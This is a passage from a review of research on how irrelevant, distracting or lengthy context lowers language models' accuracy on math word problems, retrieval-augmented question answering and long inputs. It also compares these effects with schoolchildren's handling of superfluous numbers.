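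Other experiments suggest that the effect can persist even when the clauses are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy still fell in GSM-DC, where the extra quantities cannot affect the answer, although its artificial wording makes it hard to compare with GSM-NoOp. Qu and Gomes provide a closer comparison because a person chose their clauses. The clauses that hinted at an operation still reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy considerably. However, that model is weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and one person can misjudge whether a clause is irrelevant.

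The audit is good evidence that questionable clauses caused a large part of the drop in Sturgeon's unaudited set, and probably in the original. The exact share is unknown because the audit doesn't separate unclear questions from clear ones that are hard for models. Human labels would help, and so would checking whether the models' wrong answers match a sensible second reading, as $39 did in the problem about the donated loaves.

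### Statistical critiques of GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* also tested models on problems with changed names and numbers but no added clause. Scores varied between versions of the test and were usually lower than on the 100 original questions. Mirzadeh's group took this as evidence that the models were not reasoning formally. Two later analyses dispute this part of the paper.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) argued that the variation was unsurprising. A model with a fixed chance p of solving each question will still score differently on different sets of 100 questions, just as 100 coin tosses don't always give 50 heads. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score is √(100p(1 − p)), or about 4.4 points when p is 0.74. Llama3-8B scored 74% on the original questions and between about 69% and 81% on the new sets, a range that chance can easily explain.

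The same formula explains why scores varied more on harder problems, since p(1 − p) grows as p falls from near 1 towards 1/2. Mirzadeh's group interpreted the growing spread as a sign that models found it harder to match patterns, but the spread would grow for any solver whose accuracy fell in this way.

Ivanova's group then tested whether each of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions. Three did, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. Taken together, the results were some evidence of a decline, though the critics considered it weak.

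Part of any decline could come from harder arithmetic. In the paper's main example template, the original question has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. The new versions use totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200. Ivanova's group measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition to estimate the effect of these larger numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance of getting all three calculations right fell from 86.6% to 82.1%. This drop of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama3-8B, the estimated effect was less than 1 point.

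In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the models instead of relying on published averages. Their analysis allowed for some templates being harder than others, so that 50 versions of an easy question didn't count as 50 independent successes. Eight of the 20 models (40%) showed a significant change, but testing that many models makes it more likely that some will do so by chance. After they corrected for this, only the change for Microsoft's phi-2 was still significant. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% on the original questions to 39.7% on the new ones.

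They also confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger across the dataset, contrary to what Mirzadeh's group had reported. When they allowed for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also prompted phi-2 to write a short Python program and had a computer do the arithmetic. It then scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new ones. Its earlier 20-point drop had probably come from arithmetic mistakes, since it could still work out which calculations to do.

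These results don't prove that changing names and numbers has no effect. With only 100 original questions, a modest decline could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In the new runs, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the changed questions. Many of the models are closely related, so their results aren't independent, but a small real decline still seems more likely than none.

Neither analysis undermines the drop caused by irrelevant clauses. Długosz's group did not study the GSM-NoOp questions, and Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on them than on the original questions. They considered this the paper's most interesting result for the debate about reasoning. But statistics alone can't show whether the models misunderstood the clauses or interpreted them sensibly.

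### Why mentioning a fact suggests that it matters

Sturgeon's explanation draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use context to work out what a speaker means. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation, and set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities* lists these maxims, which include "Be relevant" and giving as much information as the conversation requires and no more. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later proposed a related principle, summarised in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), that listeners can presume anything deliberately communicated to them is worth the effort of processing.

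On these assumptions, mentioning a fact is evidence that it matters. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how strong that evidence can be. Let E be the hypothesis that the questioner wants Oliver's small kiwis left out of the count, and let M be the event that the questioner mentions their size. Then:

P(E | M) = P(M | E) P(E) / [P(M | E) P(E) + P(M | not E) P(not E)]

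The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that, before reading the clause, a solver thinks there is a 5% chance that the small kiwis should be excluded. A questioner who wants them excluded mentions their size half the time, and a questioner who doesn't want this mentions it 1% of the time. The probability after the mention is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 72%.

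The mention has made an unlikely reading the more likely one, so 185 is now a better guess than 190. But if irrelevant mentions are as common as relevant ones, both chances are 0.5, the solver learns nothing from the mention, and the probability stays at 5%. The two readings are equally likely if a questioner who wants every kiwi counted has about a 2.6% chance of mentioning the kiwis' size and the other numbers are unchanged.

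The 72% also assumes a 0.5 chance that a questioner who wanted the small kiwis excluded would use this wording, which seems too high. Such a questioner would probably say so directly, perhaps by adding that Oliver threw them away. Grice's maxims support this objection, because a cooperative speaker gives enough information, and "a bit smaller than average" is a poor way to ask for a subtraction. If the chance were only 2%, the probability that the questioner wanted them excluded would be 9.5%, and 190 would remain the better answer. The pragmatic argument works better for the donated loaves, because giving food away reduces what a person has left.

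How often people mention irrelevant facts depends on the kind of text. In *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such problems difficult, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) report that textbooks generally imply that every number is relevant. A model trained on textbook problems would have good reason to predict few irrelevant facts. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly suggested that the drop occurred because the models' training problems had included only the information needed to solve them. They saw the resulting errors as pattern matching, whereas Sturgeon sees them as reasonable inferences, but either process could produce the same errors.

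Solved examples can help distinguish the two explanations. A solver reasoning about the questioner's intentions should be less inclined to use an extra fact after seeing eight problems in which similar facts didn't matter. In the calculation above, those examples would raise the 1% chance of an irrelevant mention and lower the 72%. But Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 did no better after seeing such examples. This counts against a purely pragmatic explanation of their errors, although small models may be bad at learning from examples. The same test on Claude Opus 4.6 would be better evidence about Sturgeon's results.

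Ivanova's group suggested a more direct test, telling the model that some of the information might not be relevant. A similar instruction only partly fixed the problem in the GSM-IC experiment.

*DIMSUM* (2025) labelled each clause by its role. "Narration" marks the next event in a sequence, while "background" marks context that helps a reader understand the problem but isn't needed for the calculation. Llama models did considerably better on the harder problems from Mirzadeh's group with these labels. But labelling a clause "background" already marks it as unnecessary for the calculation, so the difficult judgement has to be made before the model starts.

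Outside textbooks, people often say more than they need to. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) builds a mathematical model of Gricean speakers and notes that real speakers, unlike those in the model, repeat themselves because listeners may misunderstand. People also include details out of habit or because someone else might want them. Using every number may be sensible in a school exercise, but it is a bad policy for a folder of emails written without the model's question in mind.

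### How people handle superfluous information

Children also learn to expect that the numbers in a school problem matter. Daroczy and colleagues describe a study in which 97 first and second graders read that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and were asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them used the numbers to produce an answer. They probably gave these wrong answers because they were following the convention that every school problem has a solution, not because they believed livestock could determine a person's age.

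Older pupils can be just as quick to choose an operation. *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* (Hickendorff, 2021) describes earlier research that used a problem about two children who live 17 km and 8 km from the same school. Experienced pupils tended to subtract and answer that the children live 9 km apart, without considering that their homes might be on opposite sides of the school.

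Hickendorff's own experiment was closer to the ones on language models. Hickendorff gave 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6 matched problems with and without an irrelevant number. In one, 684 people enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the pupil must work out how many finish. The version with the irrelevant number adds that the cyclists come from 10 countries.

| Grade | One step, no extra number | One step, extra number | Two steps, no extra number | Two steps, extra number |
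|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 18.5% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 35.1% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 | 65.1% | 57.6% | 49.6% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 75.6% | 73.1% | 64.1% | 58.1% |
| All pupils | 48.8% | 45.0% | 35.6% | 32.2% |

The extra number lowered average scores by 3 to 4 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Still, pupils did slightly worse with it in all eight within-grade comparisons, so a small effect seems likely. Hickendorff suggests that Dutch pupils may be used to a wide variety of problems, because their schools rely heavily on realistic situations. By the reasoning in the Bayes example, someone who often sees irrelevant details should be less inclined to use them.

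This loss is similar in size to the one Qu and Gomes measured in Llama-3.3-70B when a harmless clause contained a number. It is much smaller than most of the losses on GSM-NoOp, but saying that cyclists come from 10 countries doesn't suggest an operation the way saying that some kiwis are small does. The pupils' results are therefore weak evidence that people would ignore clauses like the one about kiwis.

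Some pupils have more trouble than these averages suggest. According to research cited in *A Joint Probabilistic Classification Model of Relevant and Irrelevant Sentences* (2014), pupils with mathematical learning disabilities struggle with all kinds of word problems, especially those that contain irrelevant information.

A person's strategy may explain part of the difference. *Robust Understanding of Word Problems with Extraneous Information* contrasts two strategies. With the first, people start building a calculation whenever the text contains a verb of change. With the second, more cautious strategy, they do so only if the text also supplies every quantity the calculation needs. The paper's computer simulation uses the cautious strategy. In experiments, people's choice of strategy correlated strongly with whether they correctly solved problems with extra information. The less cautious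 strategy resembles the models' tendency to turn "smaller" into a subtraction.

There is less evidence about adults. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* (Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues, 2020) tested adults on word problems, but varied the wording and the arithmetic difficulty and did not add superfluous facts. The human readers in Jia and Liang's test were not much misled by one added sentence, but they were looking for an answer in a paragraph and had nothing to calculate. A direct comparison would give adults the same NoOp clauses as the models. If many adults also answered 185 to the kiwi problem, that would support Sturgeon's view that the wording suggests subtracting.

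## Experiments with retrieved passages

In the math experiments, someone wrote the extra sentence on purpose. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks passages from a large collection because they resemble the question, then places them in the model's input. The useless passages therefore tend to mention the right people and places but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

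### How a search system ranks passages

A typical RAG system works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into passages, often of about 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well.
3. The system scores each passage, usually by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and keeps the passages with the highest scores. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the best results.
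4. The system puts the chosen passages and the question into the language model's prompt.

Older methods such as BM25 skip the encoder and score a passage by the words it shares with the question.

None of these scores measures whether a passage answers the question. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question about the color of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the color of his wife Joséphine's horse is very similar to the question but doesn't help answer it. They also searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for answers to questions that people had typed into Google. The top result from Contriever, a neural search model, contained a correct answer only 25% of the time, and the top ten results included one 61% of the time. BM25 did a little better, at 30% and 67%. These figures overstate how often the searches found an answer, because they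 count any passage that contains the words of the answer, even by coincidence.

### Useful, useless and random passages

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) require that relevant retrieved passages improve a model's performance and that irrelevant ones not reduce it. These requirements are versions of responsiveness and insertion invariance, applied to average scores instead of single answers.

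"Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context" tested Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, on five sets of questions. The model answered with no passage, with the top Google result for the question, with a result ranked around tenth, or with the top result for a different question.

| Question set | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Result for another question |
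|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 29.6 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| 2WikiMQA (linked facts) | 32.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 |
| Bamboogle (linked facts) | 47.4 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, with common sense) | 65.6 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 22.1 |

Good search results helped a lot on factual questions. On StrategyQA, which includes questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros, even the top result made answers worse, probably because no web page discusses such questions.

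The solved examples in the prompt had a large effect on these scores, which come from a prompt whose examples contained no passages. When each example included its top search result, scores on questions paired with another question's passage fell from 28.2 to 17.2 on Natural Questions and from 27.0 to 13.7 on 2WikiMQA. The passages in those examples were nearly always useful, and the model seems to have learned to rely on whatever text came with the question.

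Related and unrelated passages also caused different kinds of mistakes. When a low-ranked result led to a wrong answer on Natural Questions, that answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% when the passage was for another question. So the model copied wrong answers more often from related text. On the datasets that need several steps, it sometimes looped without ever reaching an answer.

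#### Filtering passages by entailment

Yoran's group tried to remove the harm with a second, much smaller model trained to detect entailment, or whether one text implies another. The system answered each question twice, once with the retrieved text and once without it. It used the first answer if the smaller model classified it as implied by the text, and the second answer otherwise.

The filter worked very well against useless passages. On 2WikiMQA, it raised the score with a passage for another question from 27.0 to 32.0, the same as the score with no passage. But it also lowered the score with the top search result from 56.0 to 39.9, which eliminated about two thirds of the benefit of searching.

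The researchers looked at cases where the filter rejected a passage that had helped. In about half of them, the small model was wrong, because the text did imply the answer. In at least a third of the others, the answer was correct but the text alone did not imply it. A passage may supply one fact needed for the answer when the model learned another in training, and an entailment test will miss the passage's value.

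#### Training on a mixture

They also trained Llama-2-13B on a mixture of top results, low-ranked results and results for other questions. About 1,000 examples were enough for Natural Questions. The trained model scored 45.7 with the top result and 33.8 with a result for another question. A model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1, so the irrelevant text did almost no harm on average.

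Training only on top results gave a score similar to the mixture's when the passage was good (46.3) but a lower one when it was useless (31.4). On 2WikiMQA the gap was wider, with 41.6 for the mixture and 37.5 for top results alone. The reading system retrained in 2017 was given only useless additions and learned a shortcut. The mixture included both useful and useless passages, so ignoring the passage would have lowered the model's score in training. This is a mild test, though, because a result for another question is fairly easy to recognize as useless.

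### Why random passages seemed to help

Cuconasu's group put two kinds of passages in front of a "gold" passage, one known to contain the answer. Some were high-ranking search results that were on the right subject but lacked the answer, and others were picked at random from Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, with the gold passage always next to the question.

| Passages added | Related but without the answer | Random |
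|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding a single related passage lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. The results in the random column drew more attention because they suggested that padding a prompt with junk could improve the answers. This model gained only about 2 points, and only after the first few random passages had lowered its accuracy. Another model, MPT, rose from 21.5% to 29.3%. When Llama 2 worked from four ordinary search results with no guaranteed gold passage, adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Strings of random words also helped.

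*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these results and traced most of the benefit to the prompt's instructions and a limit on reply length. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens (words or parts of words), or to reply "NO-RES" if the documents had no answer. The software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Models often refused to answer or were cut off before answering, and this happened more often when the prompt was short.

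The problem is clearest with Llama 3. With the original prompt, it scored 14.6% when given only the gold passage and 68.7% when 12 random passages were added. But 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by a note about the token limit. Mazuryk's group then used the model's proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the option to refuse. With these changes, Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages added.

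Adding random passages lowered the scores of all five models tested this way by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. One of them, Qwen2.5, still gained about 2 points with a differently worded prompt, so the effect hasn't vanished completely, but it doesn't justify padding prompts with irrelevant text.

The original experiments used the same bad prompt to measure the harm from related passages, and Mazuryk's group repeated that part only on Llama 2 and MPT, so the size of the original drop is also doubtful. Later experiments with other prompts and newer models still show harm, but less of it.

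### Scoring a passage by its distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the split between related and random passages with a number. They gave a model one question q and one passage p, and told it to answer from the passage or else output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of the passage is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the start of that refusal. They scored only passages that neither contained the reference answer nor implied it, so refusing was always the right response. A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly abstains, and a score near 1 means that it almost certainly answers.

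The formula doesn't compare the model's behavior with and without the passage. If a model ignores the instruction and answers from memory, every passage gets a high score, even one that had no influence. This happened with Falcon-3-3B, a small model that often failed to abstain regardless of the passage. Amiraz's group therefore recommends using the score to rank passages for the same question. That reduces the problem, but a high score is still weak evidence that the passage caused the answer.

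A second experiment tested whether the score predicts damage. The researchers put a gold passage in the prompt with either a weak distractor (score below 0.2) or a hard one (score above 0.8), and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
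| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Hard distractors lowered performance by 6 to 12 points across the seven models tested, far more than weak ones did. The score therefore also applies in the situation that matters in practice, where the prompt contains the correct evidence too. The largest model's performance fell the least, but a single passage still lowered it by about 6 points.

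Amiraz's group had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write several kinds of misleading passage. Those that only discussed a closely related topic were the least distracting on average. Passages that gave a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as saying that something "may" be the case, were the most distracting of the kinds Claude wrote. Models may be misled more by a possible answer than by a related topic.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on hard distractors made it better at resisting unhelpful passages but slightly worse at using helpful ones. The researchers trained the model on 800 questions, paired either with ordinary search results or with the hardest distractors they could find. Training on the distractors raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 21.0% to 32.0% when no passage contained the answer and the model had to rely on memory, but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.8% when a passage did contain the answer.

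### Whether better search returns worse distractors

A useless passage that a good search system ranks highly may also be more likely to mislead a language model. Amiraz's group found that useless passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down. When a reranker was added, the useless passages in the top positions were even more distracting.

Cuconasu's group saw something similar with ADORE, a search model trained on "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but aren't. They had hoped it would return less misleading text. But when they added one related passage to the gold one, Llama 2 scored slightly lower with a passage from ADORE (40.7%) than with one from Contriever (42.8%).

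But both experiments look only at the passages that lack the answer. Better search also finds the answer more often. Let h be the chance that the results contain the evidence, a the model's accuracy when they do, and b its accuracy when they don't. Overall accuracy is

h × a + (1 − h) × b

In an invented example, an old search system finds the evidence half the time (h = 0.5), and the model's accuracy is 80% when the evidence is found (a = 0.80) and 20% when it is not (b = 0.20), so overall accuracy is 50%. A better system finds the evidence 60% of the time but returns more harmful distractors, which lower a to 0.78 and b to 0.15. Overall accuracy still rises to 52.8%. A case study in *R³AG* (2026), which describes a method for choosing between search systems, illustrates the ordinary point that weak search returns useless documents and leads to failures that effective search avoids.

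Retrieving more passages is different from improving their ranking. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) increased the number of passages from two to five. The search then found the right source for 83.4% of questions, up from 72.6%, but exact answers fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, and five passages nearly filled its 512-token input, so text cut from the input may explain part of the fall.

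#### Results on newer small models

Several recent experiments confirm that small models still have trouble with retrieved text. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), adding passages that resembled the question but were irrelevant lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 59%. The original context stayed in the prompt, so missing evidence can't explain the drop.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports a larger loss. On questions that a model with 7 billion parameters had answered correctly from memory, adding search results lowered the score by 51.2 points. Adding passages chosen to contain the answer lowered it by 41.6 points, which would be strange if irrelevance were the cause. The scoring required an exact match, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but worded differently. Because only questions the model had already answered correctly were included,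 the score started at 100% and could only fall.

The model could answer 18.5% of the questions without search, and on these, searching lowered its score by 51.2 points. On the other 81.5%, searching raised its score by 8.0 points. The overall change was therefore 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. For this model and scoring rule, searching every time was worse than never searching.

Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily prevent distraction. *TRIO* (2026) replaced one or three of the top five passages with passages ranked around 1,000th, and found that Search-R1, a system built on step-by-step reasoning, was more sensitive to this than other methods. But replacing a passage can also remove the evidence, so the test doesn't separate distraction from missing information. One of the compared methods scored higher on Bamboogle with three passages replaced than with one, which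 suggests considerable chance variation.

The models in these recent tests have at most about 8 billion parameters. In Amiraz's results, the smallest models were the most easily distracted, so the leading models of December 2026 are probably distracted less.

### Asking whether the passages suffice

All the experiments so far examine what is wrong with a passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether the retrieved text as a whole contains enough information. It defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context.

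The definition deliberately leaves out the reference answer, because a working system has none to check against. A context can therefore be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer, if the text itself is wrong.

One of their examples is the question of which country Ali lives in. The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient. The added sentence doesn't name a country, and a filter that assessed it alone would probably discard it.

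To label cases in bulk, Joren's group had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 83% for an entailment model given the reference answer and 81% for a simple search for the answer's words. The group found the context insufficient for more than half of the questions in Musique, a popular test set that comes with its own passages.

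The human-labeled cases show what three leading models of 2024 did. When a model gave neither a correct nor a wrong answer, it abstained.

| Model | Correct, sufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context | Correct, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% |

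Better search can't fix the errors in the "wrong, sufficient context" column, because the retrieved text already contained the needed information. The errors in the last column are failures to abstain. Joren's group suspect that the mere presence of text makes models more confident. In their larger tests, Gemini declined to answer 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval should help a model answer more questions, but 40% wrong answers on insufficient text is too many.

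On the larger, ordinary test sets, models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some were facts the models had learned in training. In other cases the text gave part of the answer and the model supplied the rest, as Yoran's group had also found. A rule that made the model abstain whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren's group instead used both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence to decide when the model should answer. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share it got right by 2% to 10%.

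### Four definitions applied to one question

These experiments use at least four notions of irrelevance. A passage can be off the topic, lack the answer, do harm to a model, or fail to suffice for an answer. One question from Amiraz's paper is enough to separate them: when did the cartoon *One Piece* first air on Cartoon Network? The reference answer is April 2005. Take three passages:

- Dub: a new English version of the series appeared on Cartoon Network on September 29, 2007.
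- Broadcasters: in 2003, several Southeast Asian networks were negotiating for the series.
- Library: a town library reopened in April 2005. This one is invented, and the other two come from the paper.

| Passage | Off topic? | Lacks the reference answer? | Harmful? | Insufficient alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dub | No | Yes | Yes, DE = 1.00 on all seven models | Arguably not |
| Broadcasters | No | Yes | Hardly, DE at most 0.14 | Yes |
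| Library | Yes | No | Not scored | Yes |

No two columns match, and those for topic and absence of the answer are opposite for every passage. The library passage contains the words "April 2005", so a search for the answer would count it as relevant and Amiraz's procedure would exclude it from scoring. Short answers often appear in passages by coincidence. Muthyam notes that "South" and "5,000" turn up in many unrelated passages, and so counted a search as successful only if it found the original source.

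The dub passage is the hardest to classify. A reader who had only this passage could plausibly answer "September 29, 2007", which would make the context sufficient and the answer wrong. A more careful reader might suspect that a new version implies an earlier one and call the context insufficient.

If the prompt already contains a passage giving the April 2005 date, none of the three additions changes the reference answer, so all three are irrelevant by the working definition from the math experiments. But when Llama-3.2-3B was given the correct passage followed by the one about the dub, it answered September 29, 2007.

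Sufficiency is a property of such a set as a whole, so it doesn't show which passages in it are useless. If only two passages give the right date, the set remains sufficient when either one is removed, but not when both are.

#### Harm depends on the model

We can judge a passage's topic, whether it lacks the answer and whether it is sufficient without running the model that will use it, but judging whether it is harmful requires running that model. Another of Amiraz's questions is which movie has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). One misleading passage includes the claim that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, labelled as a popular misconception. This passage was a hard distractor for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with a distracting effect of 1.00 for both, but a weak one for Llama-3.3-70B, at 0.04. The effect for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.44.

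Amiraz's group argue that the effect is nonetheless mostly a property of the passage, because different models' scores were strongly correlated. But they measured rank correlation, which shows only that models rank passages similarly. Two models can rank passages identically even if one is distracted by nearly all of them and the other by almost none.

Models sometimes differ in which of two passages distracts them more. For a question about the first airbag in a car, the researchers scored how distracting two passages were, one about the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo and the other about airbag patents from the 1950s. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the Porsche passage scored 1.00 and the patent passage 0.00. With Llama-3.2-3B, they scored 0.38 and 0.69. Removing the passage that is more distracting for one model would therefore leave the other with the passage that distracts it more.

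## Experiments with long inputs, agent histories and clinical notes

A model working as an agent may receive tens of thousands of words before the question it has to answer. Lengthening an input this much moves the useful text to a different position, gives the model more text to process, and may add text that resembles the evidence. It matters which of these changes causes errors, because each has a different remedy. A designer could reorder the input to deal with position, cut it to deal with length, or filter it to deal with content. Several groups have tried to vary one factor while holding the others constant, with mixed success.

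### The position of the evidence

Position is the easiest factor to isolate, because an experimenter can reorder passages without adding or removing any. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were the most relevant search results that did not contain it. They then moved the answer passage from the front of the list towards the back.

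Models generally did best when the passage containing the answer came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only that passage, and 56.1% when it received no passages. When it received 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the middle, its score could fall below its score with no passages.

A second task used meaningless text. Each input was a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the right pair was in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the list made this task easy, but doing the same with the Wikipedia passages barely helped. Finding an exact match is apparently a different problem from picking the right passage among similar ones.

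Later tests found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) extended the inputs to 128,000 tokens and found that models were generally biased toward the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better with the evidence in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on finding a single sentence hidden at one of 11 positions in a long text, and position made no notable difference. A rule such as "put the important part first" therefore won't hold for every model and task. Position may still matter on harder tasks, though, since finding one sentence is simpler than choosing among 30 competing passages.

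### Length without content

Length is harder to isolate because extra words nearly always have some content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came close by using blank space as filler. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put the filler between them. One example gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. Without the filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, its output correctly derives x2 = 100, but then treats x2 as unknown and ends without solving for x3.

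The researchers first checked whether models could still find the evidence by having them recite it word for word. When unrelated essays were added as filler to bring inputs to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. However, the model recited the evidence and solved the problems in separate runs, so it may not have used the evidence when solving a problem, even if it could repeat it on request.

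Replacing the essays with spaces reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy fell by at least 7% on every task for both Llama and Mistral-7B. Llama's accuracy fell by 48% on a task that only requires adding three numbers from a list.

Du's group then hid the filler completely by blocking the model's attention to everything except the evidence and the question. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens.

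| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral-7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School math | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

The content of the filler cannot explain these losses, because the models had no access to it. The models saw the same text as in the short version, except that the evidence and the question were 30,000 positions apart. The experiment therefore measures the effect of distance, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. To control for distance, the researchers also put spaces before the evidence and left the question right after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, but the models could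 attend to the spaces. No version removed both the distance and the visible filler.

Inserting spaces clearly doesn't change the correct answer, so these two models fail insertion invariance even when nobody could dispute the reference answer. The larger commercial models did better. GPT-4o added the three numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces inserted and lost 7 points on school math, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school math. The published figures for Claude are identical on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error, so they are best set aside.

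One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the recited text. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's score on school math from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model recites all the evidence it needs, which is easy when the evidence forms one block at the start of the input. In a real document, the model would first have to judge which parts are relevant.

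### Misleading passages at a fixed length

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held length fixed and varied the content. Each input contained one passage with the answer, surrounded by distractors of similar size in random order. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a word-matching search had ranked highly for the question, minus any that contained the answer. The easy ones repeated a few sentences such as "The grass is green." These are the scores on Google queries with inputs of 128,000 tokens:

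| Share of distractors that were hard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 68.0% | 91.5% |
| 1% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 42.5% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 45.5% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 70.5% | 34.0% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 77.5% |

For Llama, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss, when they would have caused only 10% if each one did equal harm. The paper compares this effect to a drop of ink in water.

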